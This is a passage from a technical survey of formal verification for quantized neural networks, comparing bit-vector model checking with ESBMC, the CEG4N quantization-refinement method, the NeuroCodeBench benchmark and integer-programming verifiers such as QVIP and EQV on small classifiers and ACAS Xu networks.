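In all other cases the table approximates the deployed function. Sena and colleagues recommend an error much smaller than the step of the fixed-point format, but even an error that small can change the result if it moves a value across a rounding boundary. To make a proof hold for the deployed function, one could let the solver choose any output within ε of the table's value, much as with an undisclosed rounding rule. Counterexamples would again need checking on the device.

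The experiments don't always follow the recommendation. Most use tables from −6 to 6 at intervals of 0.01, with an error of up to 0.0025 for the sigmoid. With 4 fractional bits, the fixed-point step is 1/16, so this error is small. With 16 fractional bits, the step is about 0.000015, and the table can be off by more than 160 steps.

Sena and colleagues tested how the spacing affects the verdicts, using 156 queries from the two small networks described below. Between steps of 0.1 and 0.01, one verdict changed: a counterexample disappeared and the property held. With steps of 0.001, ESBMC ran out of memory on all 62 queries that had a counterexample at 0.01, but on only 4 of the 94 others. The intervals may have settled most of those without much use of the table. (The paper's section on limitations gives the resolution as three decimal places, but this test led the group to choose two.)

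They also ran every counterexample through a MATLAB version of the network without tables, and all of them were real. This check can't be applied to the properties that ESBMC declared safe, because there is no input to test. The table might have made ESBMC miss a counterexample to one of those properties.

### The 52 test cases

The test cases come from two small neural networks. One classifies irises into three species from four petal and sepal measurements, using 7 hidden neurons with tanh activations. The other recognizes the five vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images, using hidden layers of 10 and 4 neurons with sigmoid activations. Together they have 359 weights, compared with more than 52,000 in the digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues.

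All the properties are forms of local robustness. For each species, nine regions surround a typical flower and extend over 1% to 50% of each measurement's range, which gives 27 properties. For each vowel, five regions surround its ideal image, with sizes from 10 to 120 grey levels, which gives 25. The following counts come from combining the paper's tables:

| Word length | Flowers: safe | Flowers: counterexample | Vowels: safe | Vowels: counterexample |
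|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 23 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 16 bits | 24 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| 32 bits | 25 | 2 | 6 | 19 |

The vowel network is easy to attack. Sena and colleagues suggest that the small datasets produced networks with little robustness. Most of the vowel queries therefore test how fast the method finds attacks and provide little evidence of how well it proves robustness.

Most runs finished within minutes on a server with 128 GB of memory, although the times varied by a factor of about a million. The runs had no time limit, and those the paper lists as timeouts ran out of memory. The 2020 version of the method, which checked code for graphics processors, needed a median of about 46 hours per query on vowel images. The newer version changed several things at once, so the two figures don't show which change helped most.

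### What each optimization contributed

Sena and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time and repeated the queries at 8, 16 and 32 bits:

| Change from the best set-up | Effect |
|---|---|
| Boolector or Bitwuzla instead of Yices | Slower on most queries, in some cases by a factor of 100 |
| Z3 instead of Yices | Most queries unfinished |
| No expression simplification | Every query ran out of memory |
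| No slicing | Slightly slower |
| No constant propagation | No difference |
| Solver calls while building the formula | No improvement |

On their own, Frama-C's intervals made some queries up to 100 times faster than a run without intervals, but only where the property held. To prove a property, the solver has to rule out every input, and the intervals remove many possibilities at once. To find an attack, it needs only one input that violates the property, which was apparently easy to find here. ESBMC's own interval analysis had almost no effect. It works only on integer variables, and the programs also contain many floating-point ones.

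Two of the null results may be due to the choice of networks. Constant propagation had no fixed inputs to propagate. Calling the solver early helps when it can remove a ReLU, as in the example with x + 4y, but both networks use tanh or sigmoid functions, which the tables had already replaced. The result could be different on a ReLU network.

The solvers rank in almost the reverse of the order Giacobbe and colleagues found on their 6-bit digit classifier, where Boolector finished and Yices2 did not. Sena and colleagues suspect that Yices benefits from ESBMC's formulas, which contain arrays and uninterpreted functions as well as bit-vectors. Their queries are also far smaller. A user with a different network should try several solvers.

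The command line in the paper switches off ESBMC's checks for out-of-bounds array accesses, invalid pointers and division by zero, so the experiments don't show whether QNNVerifier would find such errors in a real library. These are ordinary programming errors that only a method based on code can find.

### Does the order of additions matter?

In 2020, Giacobbe and colleagues made Boolector about 11 times faster at 6 bits by adding a neuron's products in a balanced tree instead of a chain. Sena and colleagues repeated the comparison with two C versions of each program, one using a chain, written as a loop, and the other using a balanced tree. The two versions took almost the same time, and their verdicts matched except on one vowel query, where the balanced version ran out of memory.

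They explain this by saying that ESBMC rearranges long sums itself, so both programs lead to similar formulas. If that is right, the two results agree, because the layout matters to the solver but the programmer doesn't have to think about it. They also describe balancing as crucial, but the evidence for that is weak. The only related test switched off all expression simplification together, so any of the other rules could have caused the failures.

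It is also unclear how ESBMC could rearrange these sums. Each addition is a call to fxp_add, and if that function tests for overflow, the formula has a test between consecutive additions. The simplifier would have to prove that these tests never fail before it could treat the calls as one long sum.

The size of the networks could explain the result without any rearranging. The longest sum in the vowel network has 25 products, so a product passes through at most 24 additions in a chain and 5 in a tree. The longest sum in the flower network has 7 products, which gives 6 and 3. For the digit classifier, the figures are 783 and 10. Both layouts contain the same number of additions and differ only in depth, although Sena and colleagues write that balancing makes the formula smaller. With sums as short as those in the vowel and flower networks, the solver may spend most of its time on the tables.

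Other differences between the experiments, such as the choice of solver, could also play a part. Giacobbe and colleagues saw the effect with Boolector, while Sena and colleagues ran Yices. The separate positive and negative sums in *Neural Model Checking* suggest that the form of a sum can still matter when a program passes the formula straight to a solver.

Comparing the formulas that ESBMC generates from the two C programs would show whether it rebalances the sums. Running both programs on a network with several hundred inputs per neuron would show whether the order matters at that size. Until someone makes these comparisons, it is safer to write long sums in balanced form, provided that regrouping doesn't change the device's result.

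### From 6 to 32 bits

Sena and colleagues also checked the 52 properties at every word length up to 32 bits, starting from 6 bits for the flower properties and 7 for the vowel properties. Verification time tended to increase with word length up to about 15 bits, as Giacobbe and colleagues had found between 6 and 10 bits. From 16 bits on, this trend almost disappeared.

The verdicts changed mostly at short word lengths. These are three of the less stable properties:

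| Property | Safe at | Counterexample at |
|---|---|---|
| Versicolor, 40% region | 6, 8, and 12 to 32 bits | 7, 9, 10 and 11 bits |
| Letter A, 20 grey levels | 7 to 13 bits | 14 bits and above, apart from two runs without a verdict |
| Setosa, 50% region | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8 to 31 bits |

Sena and colleagues attribute the changes to the size of the regions. Each network has a largest region in which it is robust, and near that size a small change in the arithmetic can change the verdict. For the letter A, a developer who verified the network at 13 bits and then deployed it at 16 would have shipped one vulnerable to a known kind of attack.

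The verdicts stop changing at about 12 bits for the flowers and 14 for the vowels, apart from a few cases such as the setosa property. Sena and colleagues conclude that developers can quantize aggressively as long as they verify the result. The tables may explain part of this stability. The whole part takes 6 and 7 of those bits, which leaves 6 and 7 fractional bits, or steps of 1/64 and 1/128. The tables' step of 0.01 lies between the two. Extra bits make the weights and inputs more precise, but the table still rounds each neuron's sum to two decimals. This could also be why the running time stops growing.

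All 27 flower properties hold at 6 bits, even for the largest regions. Sena and colleagues attribute this to the effects of quantized computation, but some of the properties may hold only because their regions contain no inputs. The whole part takes up all six bits, so an input between 0 and 1 can only be stored as 0 or 1. If the unknown inputs are fixed-point numbers, a region that contains neither value for one of the measurements allows no input, and ESBMC would accept any assertion about it. At 7 bits, where 0.5 can also be stored, eight properties fail. As with the earlier bit-vector query, a second run would reveal the problem, this time with an assertion that is always false, which ESBMC should accept only if the region allows no input.

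The paper is also unclear about the 8-bit format of the vowel network. The network's sums can reach 53.9, which takes seven bits for the sign and whole part. But the paper's comparison of attacks at different word lengths gives ⟨4, 4⟩ as an example of a coarse format, and the largest value in that format is 7.9375. If the 8-bit queries used it, sums could overflow, and some of the verdicts in that row would reflect overflow instead of rounding.

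### Comparison with Marabou and Neurify

Sena and colleagues found no other tool for quantized networks with source code they could reliably run, so they compared their method with two verifiers for real-valued networks. Marabou splits a query into cases, and Neurify bounds each neuron with symbolic intervals and splits ReLUs where the bounds are too loose. The researchers ran the comparison on one property of ACAS Xu, the one on which the existing tools time out least. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that recommend turns to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

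| Tool | Networks proved safe, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Marabou | 32 |
| Neurify | 45 |
| ESBMC with 32-bit fixed point | 45 |

ESBMC was considerably faster than Marabou. Neurify was faster than ESBMC on most networks when using up to 22 processors, but slower on 24 of the 45 when using a single thread. The ACAS Xu networks are much larger than the flower and vowel classifiers. The paper describes layers of 300 neurons, but the published networks have 300 hidden neurons in total, in six layers of 50.

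The 32-bit format makes this comparison less even than it seems. To rule out overflow, Sena and colleagues gave the integer part 28 bits, which left 4 for the fraction. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so worst-case bounds multiply from layer to layer. If each of the seven weight layers multiplies the bound by 15, it passes 2^27, the limit of a signed 28-bit number.

With four fractional bits, every weight becomes a multiple of 1/16, and weights close to zero round to zero. The 45 networks ESBMC checked may therefore behave quite differently from the ones Marabou and Neurify checked, and may be easier to verify if many of their weights are zero. The paper doesn't report whether the rounded networks still give good advice to an aircraft. The result shows that the method can handle ReLU networks with 300 hidden neurons, but a fair test of speed would need a format that preserves the networks'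 behaviour. Tighter bounds from Frama-C might free enough bits for such a format.

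## Choosing word lengths and benchmarking code verifiers

QNNVerifier checks a network whose word length a developer has already chosen. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from an overlapping group, uses ESBMC, the model checker behind QNNVerifier, to choose the word length too. It searches for the smallest number of bits per layer at which a quantized network still classifies inputs as the original does. Some of the CEG4N researchers also built a benchmark to measure how often software verifiers give the right answer on neural-network code.

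### The CEG4N loop

CEG4N stands for counterexample-guided neural network quantization refinement. It alternates between guessing and checking:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines candidate solutions, proposes a number of bits for each layer. It looks for the smallest total at which the quantized network agrees with the original on a stored set of inputs.
2. CEG4N writes both networks as C code, and ESBMC searches given regions for an input on which they disagree.
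3. If ESBMC finds one, CEG4N adds it to the stored inputs and returns to step 1.
4. If ESBMC proves that there is none, CEG4N accepts the word lengths.

Testing a candidate set of word lengths on a few stored inputs is fast, so only candidates that pass need the slow proof. This filtering matters because a seven-layer network with 2 to 52 bits per layer has about 900 billion possible combinations.

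To quantize a layer to n bits, CEG4N divides the range from −m to m into 2^n − 1 steps, where m is the layer's largest weight magnitude. It rounds each weight to the nearest step and clips the result to the n-bit range. With m = 1 and n = 3, a step is 2/7, or about 0.286. A weight of 0.6 is 2.1 steps, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.571. A weight of 1 is 3.5 steps, but the largest signed 3-bit integer is 3, so it is clipped to 3, which represents 0.857.

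CEG4N quantizes only the weights and biases in this way. The C code converts them back to fractions and computes in double-precision floating point, so it has no integer accumulator and no requantization. A CEG4N proof therefore applies to a network that saves memory by storing short integers, but not to the integer arithmetic of LiteRT or CMSIS-NN. Matos and colleagues leave integer-only networks to future work and expect that these might be easier to verify.

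### Two definitions of equivalence

Two networks are top-1 equivalent on a region if both give their highest score to the same class for every input in it. The longer journal version of the work, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues, November 2023), also uses ε-equivalence, which requires each output of one network to be within ε of the other's. It applies this definition to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with ε = 0.05.

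Neither definition implies the other. If quantization changes two scores from 0.50 and 0.48 to 0.47 and 0.49, no score moves by more than 0.03, but the predicted class changes. If it changes 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the class stays the same although both scores move by 0.3. Errors under ε-equivalence can also add up. If a developer reduces a network's word length twice, and each reduction changes the scores by up to 0.05, the final scores may differ from the original ones by 0.1.

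A quantized network can be equivalent to the original without being robust, because a faithful copy of a vulnerable network is just as vulnerable. The formal property in the 2022 paper blurs this distinction. It assumes that the original assigns one class y to the whole region and requires only that the quantized network also output y. If the original changes class somewhere in the region, this check would reject a perfect copy and could accept a network that differs from it. The sample code in the paper's appendix avoids the problem by comparing the two networks directly.

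### Word lengths and running times

The 2022 experiments used small classifiers for irises, wheat seeds and MNIST digits, as well as five ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden neurons each:

| Network | Inputs allowed to vary | Bits per layer | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 3 hidden neurons | 4 | 4, 3 | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| Seeds, 2 hidden neurons | 7 | 4, 3 | 88.1% → 85.7% |
| Seeds, 15 hidden neurons | 7 | 4, 2 | 90.0% → 85.7% |
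| ACAS Xu, five networks | 5 | 5 to 14 | Not reported |
| MNIST, 10 hidden neurons | 5 or 10 of 784 | 4, 3 | 92.0% → 86.7% |
| MNIST, 25 hidden neurons | 5 or 10 of 784 | 3, 3 | 93.7% → 92.6% |

CEG4N took a few minutes on the iris, seed and ACAS Xu networks and hours on the MNIST ones. It timed out on both MNIST networks when all 784 pixels could vary.

ESBMC accepted the genetic algorithm's first proposal in every completed run. It never returned a counterexample, so CEG4N never needed a second iteration. The experiments show that ESBMC can confirm a good proposal on a small network, but they don't test whether counterexamples lead to better proposals.

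CEG4N's proofs cover little of the input space because it checks only one region per class, each around a single sample. The iris network passed its checks around three flowers but still lost ten percentage points of accuracy on the dataset. GPFQ, an existing method without proofs, did far worse on the iris network, with 23.3% accuracy, but better on the smaller MNIST network, with 91.3%. A developer would need to check test accuracy as well as the proof.

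The journal version evaluates CEG4N on 27 networks, including MNIST networks with up to six layers of 256 neurons and two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with three region sizes per network. Using ESBMC with a limit of 20 minutes per property, CEG4N succeeded in 17 of the 81 runs. Matos and colleagues also connected CEG4N to NNEquiv, a tool that divides the input region into pieces on which both networks are linear and compares the networks on each piece. Because a verifier can report false counterexamples, the newer version runs both networks on each reported counterexample and discards it if they agree. Matos Júnior's doctoral thesis (2025), *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement*, also covers this topic.

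### Programs with known answers

Measuring how often a verifier is wrong requires programs whose correct answers are already known. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) provides 607 verification questions with known answers about C code for mathematical functions, activation functions and 32 neural networks. All of the code uses 32-bit floating point, and a footnote lists quantized networks as future work. Version 2.0, described in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), has 912 questions. The property holds in 450 of them ("safe") and fails in 462 ("unsafe"). This version also contains no integer networks.

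For a function of one number, a computer can try all 4.3 billion 32-bit inputs. Such searches have found properties that hold for real numbers but fail in floating point. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. The same kind of search gives the exact worst error of a single-input network, and so shows whether the network meets any given limit on that error.

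Manino and colleagues constructed other programs so that their answers are known. For example, they turned propositional formulas into ReLU networks. The clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Another checks that x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for each input x, which, for inputs between 0 and 1, is true only at 0 and 1. The program is unsafe exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

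To generate satisfiable formulas, they chose an assignment and added random clauses that it satisfied. To generate unsatisfiable ones, they started from x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ and repeatedly split clauses. For example, replacing x₁ with (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) gives a longer but logically equivalent formula.

The answers are less certain for the 331 questions taken from VNN-COMP, the neural network verification contest. Manino and colleagues reran the contest's counterexamples on the C code and dropped two questions whose counterexamples no longer worked. For the 125 questions marked safe, they had to trust verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so rounding could make some of those answers wrong.

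### Correct, wrong and missing answers

Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP, the annual software verification contest. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per question. A false alarm is an "unsafe" answer for a safe program, and a false proof is a "safe" answer for an unsafe one:

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
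|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly. Some correct answers may be luck, since about half the programs are unsafe and the scoring is based only on the verdict. CBMC answered "unsafe" 426 times and was right 305 times, but some of those 305 answers could have come from invalid counterexamples.

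Many false alarms came from functions such as the exponential and the cosine. CBMC lets most of these functions return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine, so it reports violations that no real run produces. Adding the MUSL library's C code for these functions reduced CBMC's wrong answers from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, but increased PeSCo's from 10 to 45.

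An integer network with clamped ReLUs calls none of these functions, so it would avoid this source of error. It might still be subject to others, since all ten of PeSCo's false proofs and 24 of CBMC's false alarms occurred on the networks built from propositional formulas, which contain only ReLUs.

The verifiers did best on single layers with at most ten inputs, where ESBMC answered 72 of 86 questions. On whole networks, ESBMC mostly succeeded only on the smallest ones, such as those with layers four neurons wide. CBMC was the only verifier to answer any of the VNN-COMP questions correctly, and it got 80 of 331 right.

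The same tools would probably perform better on integer code than these figures suggest, because floating-point operations need much larger circuits. ESBMC's earlier fixed-point proofs for the ACAS Xu networks also suggest this, but those runs had no time limit and used coarsely rounded weights, so the arithmetic alone may not explain the difference.

### How far to trust a proof

False proofs are the more dangerous error, since they come with no counterexample to check. Manino and colleagues show how common they can be by testing older versions of ESBMC, which they help to develop, on the same 912 questions:

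| ESBMC version | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 73 | 10 |
| 2021 | 211 | 81 | 34 |
| 2022 | 421 | 81 | 234 |
| 2023 | 436 | 85 | 210 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 0 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The 2022 version of ESBMC answered "safe" 584 times, and 40% of those answers were wrong. The developers traced the jump in "safe" answers to a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, its method for handling loops of unknown length. They found the bug only after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench.

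The first CEG4N experiments, from 2022, used ESBMC on floating-point code, so their proofs are worth rechecking. The paper doesn't report whether ESBMC used k-induction, and the bug may not have affected the proofs. Rerunning the published programs with the 2024 or 2026 version of ESBMC would help determine whether it did. The fixed-point results of Sena and colleagues are less directly comparable, but they date from 2021, when ESBMC also gave false proofs on this benchmark.

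Known answers helped the developers find bugs. NeuroCodeBench joined SV-COMP's official test set in November 2023, according to *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024), and developers could study the programs before the next contest. ESBMC's improvement extended to programs they had not seen, because the 2024 version also made no mistakes on the 305 questions that NeuroCodeBench 2.0 added later. The ten false proofs in 2025 show that new errors can still appear.

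Correct answers would be easier to establish in a similar benchmark for integer networks, because a computer can run the real library code on every possible input to a network with few inputs. Two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536 possible combinations, and three have about 16.8 million. The benchmark could also include the rounding rules, saturation and overflow that the floating-point programs leave out.

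### Integer code as shipped

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to prove a property such as local robustness for the integer inference code of a library like LiteRT or CMSIS-NN, though a limited search could have missed one. Researchers have tested shipped code against a reference and proved parts of accelerator hardware correct.

*Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) tests 8-bit networks on two microcontrollers. The outputs on the first, an ESP32-S3, had to match those of TensorFlow Lite's reference code exactly, on 20 photographs for one model and on a single image for each of three others. The outputs on the second, an RP2040, had to match those on the first. The comparison used the slower reference code because TensorFlow Lite's default code on the desktop computer gave different results.

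Two networks can produce the same outputs by accident if those outputs have saturated at −128 or 127, since many different sums clamp to the same value. The test therefore counts saturated outputs and compares values inside the network, including checksums of 52 convolutional layers in one model. These checks exposed defects in the deployments, but they cover only a few images, so they can't rule out a mismatch on another input.

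*TensorLift* (2026) uses a hardware accelerator's circuit design to extract a description of what each instruction computes. For VTA, an open-source accelerator, it proved 13 such descriptions equivalent to a bit-level model. Another tool derives that model from the circuit, so the proofs also depend on that tool. In an accelerator built as a grid of identical processing elements, one proof, which takes about 25 milliseconds, covers every element regardless of the grid's size. The proofs don't cover the decisions of networks that run on these accelerators.

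*EquivFusion* (2026) compares a specification written in PyTorch with the logic gates of the finished circuit, using a solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. For a design with 8-bit inputs and outputs, the solver proved that no such input exists. When the researchers extended both versions to 32-bit outputs, it found one. One possible reason is that the outputs matched in their low eight bits and differed only in higher bits, as 300 and 44 do.

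Descriptions like TensorLift's could supply the equations for a bit-vector formula of a whole network, replacing the rules that researchers copy from documentation. The formula would then model the accelerator's own rounding and overflow, but the solver would still have to handle the long sums that make these formulas hard to solve.

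## Scale compared with integer programming and real-valued verifiers

Bit-vector solvers have decided robustness queries for integer networks with up to about two thousand neurons. Integer linear programming, which expresses the same kind of arithmetic as linear inequalities over integers, has solved more queries in less time. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic handle far larger networks, but their proofs don't account for rounding on the device.

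### The largest networks

For each method, the table lists large fully connected networks on which that method settled at least some queries. Neuron counts include the inputs, and ε is in grey levels.

| Method | Neurons | Parameters | Word length | ε | Time limit | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors, balanced sums, 2020 | 890 | 52,650 | 6 to 10 bits | 1 and 2 | 16 h | 14-core Xeon, 64 GB |
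| Bit-vectors with interval analysis, 2022 rerun | 894 | 79,510 | 6 bits | 1 to 3 | 2 h | 28-core Xeon, 251 GB |
| Fixed-point theory, 2020 | 23 | about 130 | 8 bits | fairness property | – | – |
| C code with ESBMC, 2021 | 310 | 13,305 | 32 bits | ACAS Xu property | none | – |
| Integer programming, QVIP, 2022 | 894 | 79,510 | 4 to 10 bits | 1 to 30 | 2 h | 28-core Xeon, 251 GB |
| Integer programming, EQV, 2023 | 1,818 | 669,706 | 8 bits | 4 to 16 | 30 min | 20-core Xeon, 64 GB |
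| Real arithmetic, Neurify, 2021 | 310 | 13,305 | real numbers | ACAS Xu property | – | – |

Only two pairs of rows are directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues ran their tool QVIP and the bit-vector encoding with interval analysis on the same images and machine. Sena and colleagues ran ESBMC and Neurify on the same property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, although their coarse 32-bit format may have changed what those networks compute. The other rows differ in training, perturbation size, time limit or machine, and usually in several.

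Neuron count is also a poor predictor of difficulty. Giacobbe and colleagues settled queries for a 6-bit convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. This is more neurons than any network in the table has, but each one has few inputs.

The real-valued verifier α,β-CROWN has won the annual contest VNN-COMP several times. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and its developers say it can handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters. All the integer methods in the table handle far smaller networks.

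### A neuron as linear inequalities

An integer programming solver such as Gurobi, the commercial solver that both QVIP and EQV use, first drops the requirement that variables be integers. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original. If it has a solution where a variable is fractional, such as 2.6, the solver splits the problem into one part where that variable is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3.

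A neuron's sum is already linear, but rounding and clamping are not. Zhang and colleagues give each possible output its own 0-or-1 variable. Take the small neuron from earlier sections, with sum s = 3x₁ − 5x₂ + 4, a division by 4 and a clamp to the range 0 to 15. For x₁ from 6 to 8 and x₂ from 1 to 3, rounding to nearest gives outputs from 2 to 6, so five variables are enough:

```
v2 + v3 + v4 + v5 + v6 = 1
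y = 2*v2 + 3*v3 + 4*v4 + 5*v5 + 6*v6
s/4 >= 1.5*v2 + 2.5*v3 + 3.5*v4 + 4.5*v5 + 5.5*v6
s/4 <  2.5*v2 + 3.5*v3 + 4.5*v4 + 5.5*v5 + 6.5*v6
```

The first line makes exactly one variable equal to 1. If that variable is v6, the second line sets the output to 6, and the last two lines require s/4 to be at least 5.5 and below 6.5. An output above 5 therefore requires s to be at least 22, which the input (8, 1) achieves.

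Every neuron takes four constraints of this kind, whatever its word length. But without interval analysis, the number of variables doubles with each additional bit, from 64 at 6 bits to 1,024 at 10.

Huang and colleagues avoid these variables in EQV. They represent the rounded value by one whole-number variable y and two inequalities:

```
y - s/4 <= 0.5
s/4 - y <= 0.5 - d
```

The small positive constant d leaves only one possible answer at a tie. For example, when s is 22, s/4 is 5.5 and only y = 6 satisfies both lines. The clamp then needs a binary variable at each end. The number of variables per neuron no longer depends on the word length.

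### QVIP against the bit-vector encoding

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the bit-vector tool of Henzinger and colleagues on four 6-bit networks, allowing two hours per query. The table gives the number of queries each tool solved, calculated from the published percentages. The last two columns give each tool's total time on the queries that the bit-vector tool solved, with each tool using one thread.

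| Network | ε | Queries | Bit-vectors | QVIP, 1 thread | QVIP, 28 threads | Bit-vector time | QVIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from 2021 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 15 s | 0.6 s |
| | 2 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 99 | 3,388 s | 1.6 s |
| | 3 | 96 | 70 | 96 | 96 | 353 s | 0.9 s |
| | 4 | 97 | 53 | 97 | 97 | 4,800 s | 10.6 s |
| MNIST, 784-100-10 | 1 | 98 | 82 | 98 | 98 | 3,074 s | 53.6 s |
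| | 2 | 100 | 22 | 97 | 97 | 3,505 s | 3.4 s |
| | 3 | 96 | 4 | 91 | 93 | 417 s | 0.3 s |
| | 4 | 99 | 0 | 80 | 87 | – | – |
| MNIST, 784-64-32-10 | 1 | 50 | 21 | 49 | 50 | 20,383 s | 11.5 s |
| | 2 | 49 | 3 | 42 | 47 | 3,759 s | 38.7 s |
| | 3 | 48 | 0 | 21 | 24 | – | – |
| | 4 | 49 | 0 | 10 | 12 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, from 2021 | 1 | 87 | 76 | 87 | 87 | 121 s | 0.8 s |
| | 2 | 90 | 73 | 90 | 90 | 4,491 s | 22.0 s |
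| | 3 | 43 | 26 | 43 | 43 | 4,937 s | 1.3 s |
| | 4 | 44 | 18 | 43 | 43 | 136 s | 0.4 s |

With one thread, QVIP solved 1,142 of the 1,244 queries and the bit-vector tool solved 640. On those 640, the bit-vector tool took 13.7 hours in total and QVIP took about two and a half minutes, making QVIP roughly 340 times faster. The speedup ranges from 24 times to almost 3,900 times across rows.

Extra threads mainly help with hard queries. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, they cut QVIP's time from 993 to 48 seconds for the 11 images on which the bit-vector tool failed, but raised it from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for the other 76. One Fashion-MNIST query remained unsolved by both tools after 24 hours.

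The two tools may not have modelled the same rounding. Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, with ties upward, whereas the formula of Henzinger and colleagues rounds down. If the tools follow the papers, they checked slightly different networks with the same weights, and their verdicts could differ on some images. The published comparison counts solved queries and doesn't report whether the verdicts agreed. The difference in rounding should hardly affect speed, because it only changes the bias.

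Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many if-then-else operations in the bit-vector formula, and the constants and bit widths written in binary, slow its solver. The long sums probably matter more, because Gurobi can bound each one directly as a linear expression.

The comparison applies to the solvers of that time. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a current bit-vector solver, such as Bitwuzla, with an integer program on the same network.

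### When longer words are easier

QVIP's results depend on word length in a surprising way. These are the shares of queries it solved within two hours on networks with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons:

| Word length | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 100% | 45% | 26% | 33% | 75% | 89% |
| 6 bits | 96% | 24% | 4% | 10% | 30% | 74% |
| 8 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
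| 10 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 8 and 10 bits, queries with ε up to 10 took three seconds or less on average. Each additional bit had roughly doubled the time for the bit-vector solver of Giacobbe and colleagues.

Robustness explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues accounted for quantization during training, and their networks with larger bit widths were more robust, although accuracy barely changed. They also found that queries are hardest when ε is close to the point where a network stops being robust. Proofs are easy well below that point, and attacks are easy to find well above it. The 6-bit network's queries become hard around ε = 6, whereas the 8-bit network's queries are all still solved at ε = 20.

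Giacobbe and colleagues instead rounded an already trained network to each word length. The two experiments differ in both training and solver, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. Running both encodings on the same networks at several word lengths would separate the two effects.

QVIP can also find the largest ε at which an image is safe. Maximizing ε directly in Gurobi worked only for small networks, so Zhang and colleagues used binary search, with one robustness query per step. They found the exact value for 68 of 100 images on a 6-bit network and 59 of 100 on a 4-bit one, in about 17 minutes per solved image. Among the solved images, the largest safe ε averaged 9 grey levels for the 6-bit network and 5 for the 4-bit one. This supports the finding that networks with more bits were more robust, although the averages leave out the images that timed out.

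### EQV and larger networks

Huang and colleagues compared EQV with QVIP but did not run the bit-vector encoding. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST queries timed out after five minutes. EQV adds linear bounds and a search for attacks to the basic integer program:

| Hidden layers | ε | QVIP | Integer program alone | With bounds | EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
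| | 8 | 100 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| | 12 | 98 | 31 | 36 | 17 |
| | 16 | 96 | 57 | 60 | 15 |
| Two of 100 | 4 | 100 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| | 8 | 100 | 77 | 38 | 32 |
| | 12 | 100 | 98 | 81 | 73 |
| | 16 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 73 |

QVIP can't represent PyTorch's quantization scheme, so the two tools ran on networks with the same layers but different weights and arithmetic. Huang and colleagues offer the comparison only for reference.

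In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, QVIP solved every query for an 8-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons at ε = 6 and ε = 10, in under a second on average. In the table above, it timed out on all 100 queries at ε = 8 for a network of the same shape. Much of this difference must come from the networks themselves, so the QVIP column doesn't measure the encoding alone. Both tools could in principle handle a network with power-of-two scales, so running them on the same one would be a fair test.

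The search for attacks follows the network's gradient, which measures how the output changes with each input. A rounded value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it gives the search no direction. Huang and colleagues therefore compute the output with the rounded value but use the gradient of the unrounded value. If the search finds an attack, EQV doesn't need the integer program.

This helps most at large ε, where many images are attackable. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons and ε = 16, it reduced the timeouts from 99 to 50, while the bounds alone did not reduce them.

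With 30 minutes per query, EQV gave these results. Each entry shows the images proved robust, the images with an attack and the undecided ones, out of 100. The remaining images are presumably those that the network misclassified:

| Network | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| Two of 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
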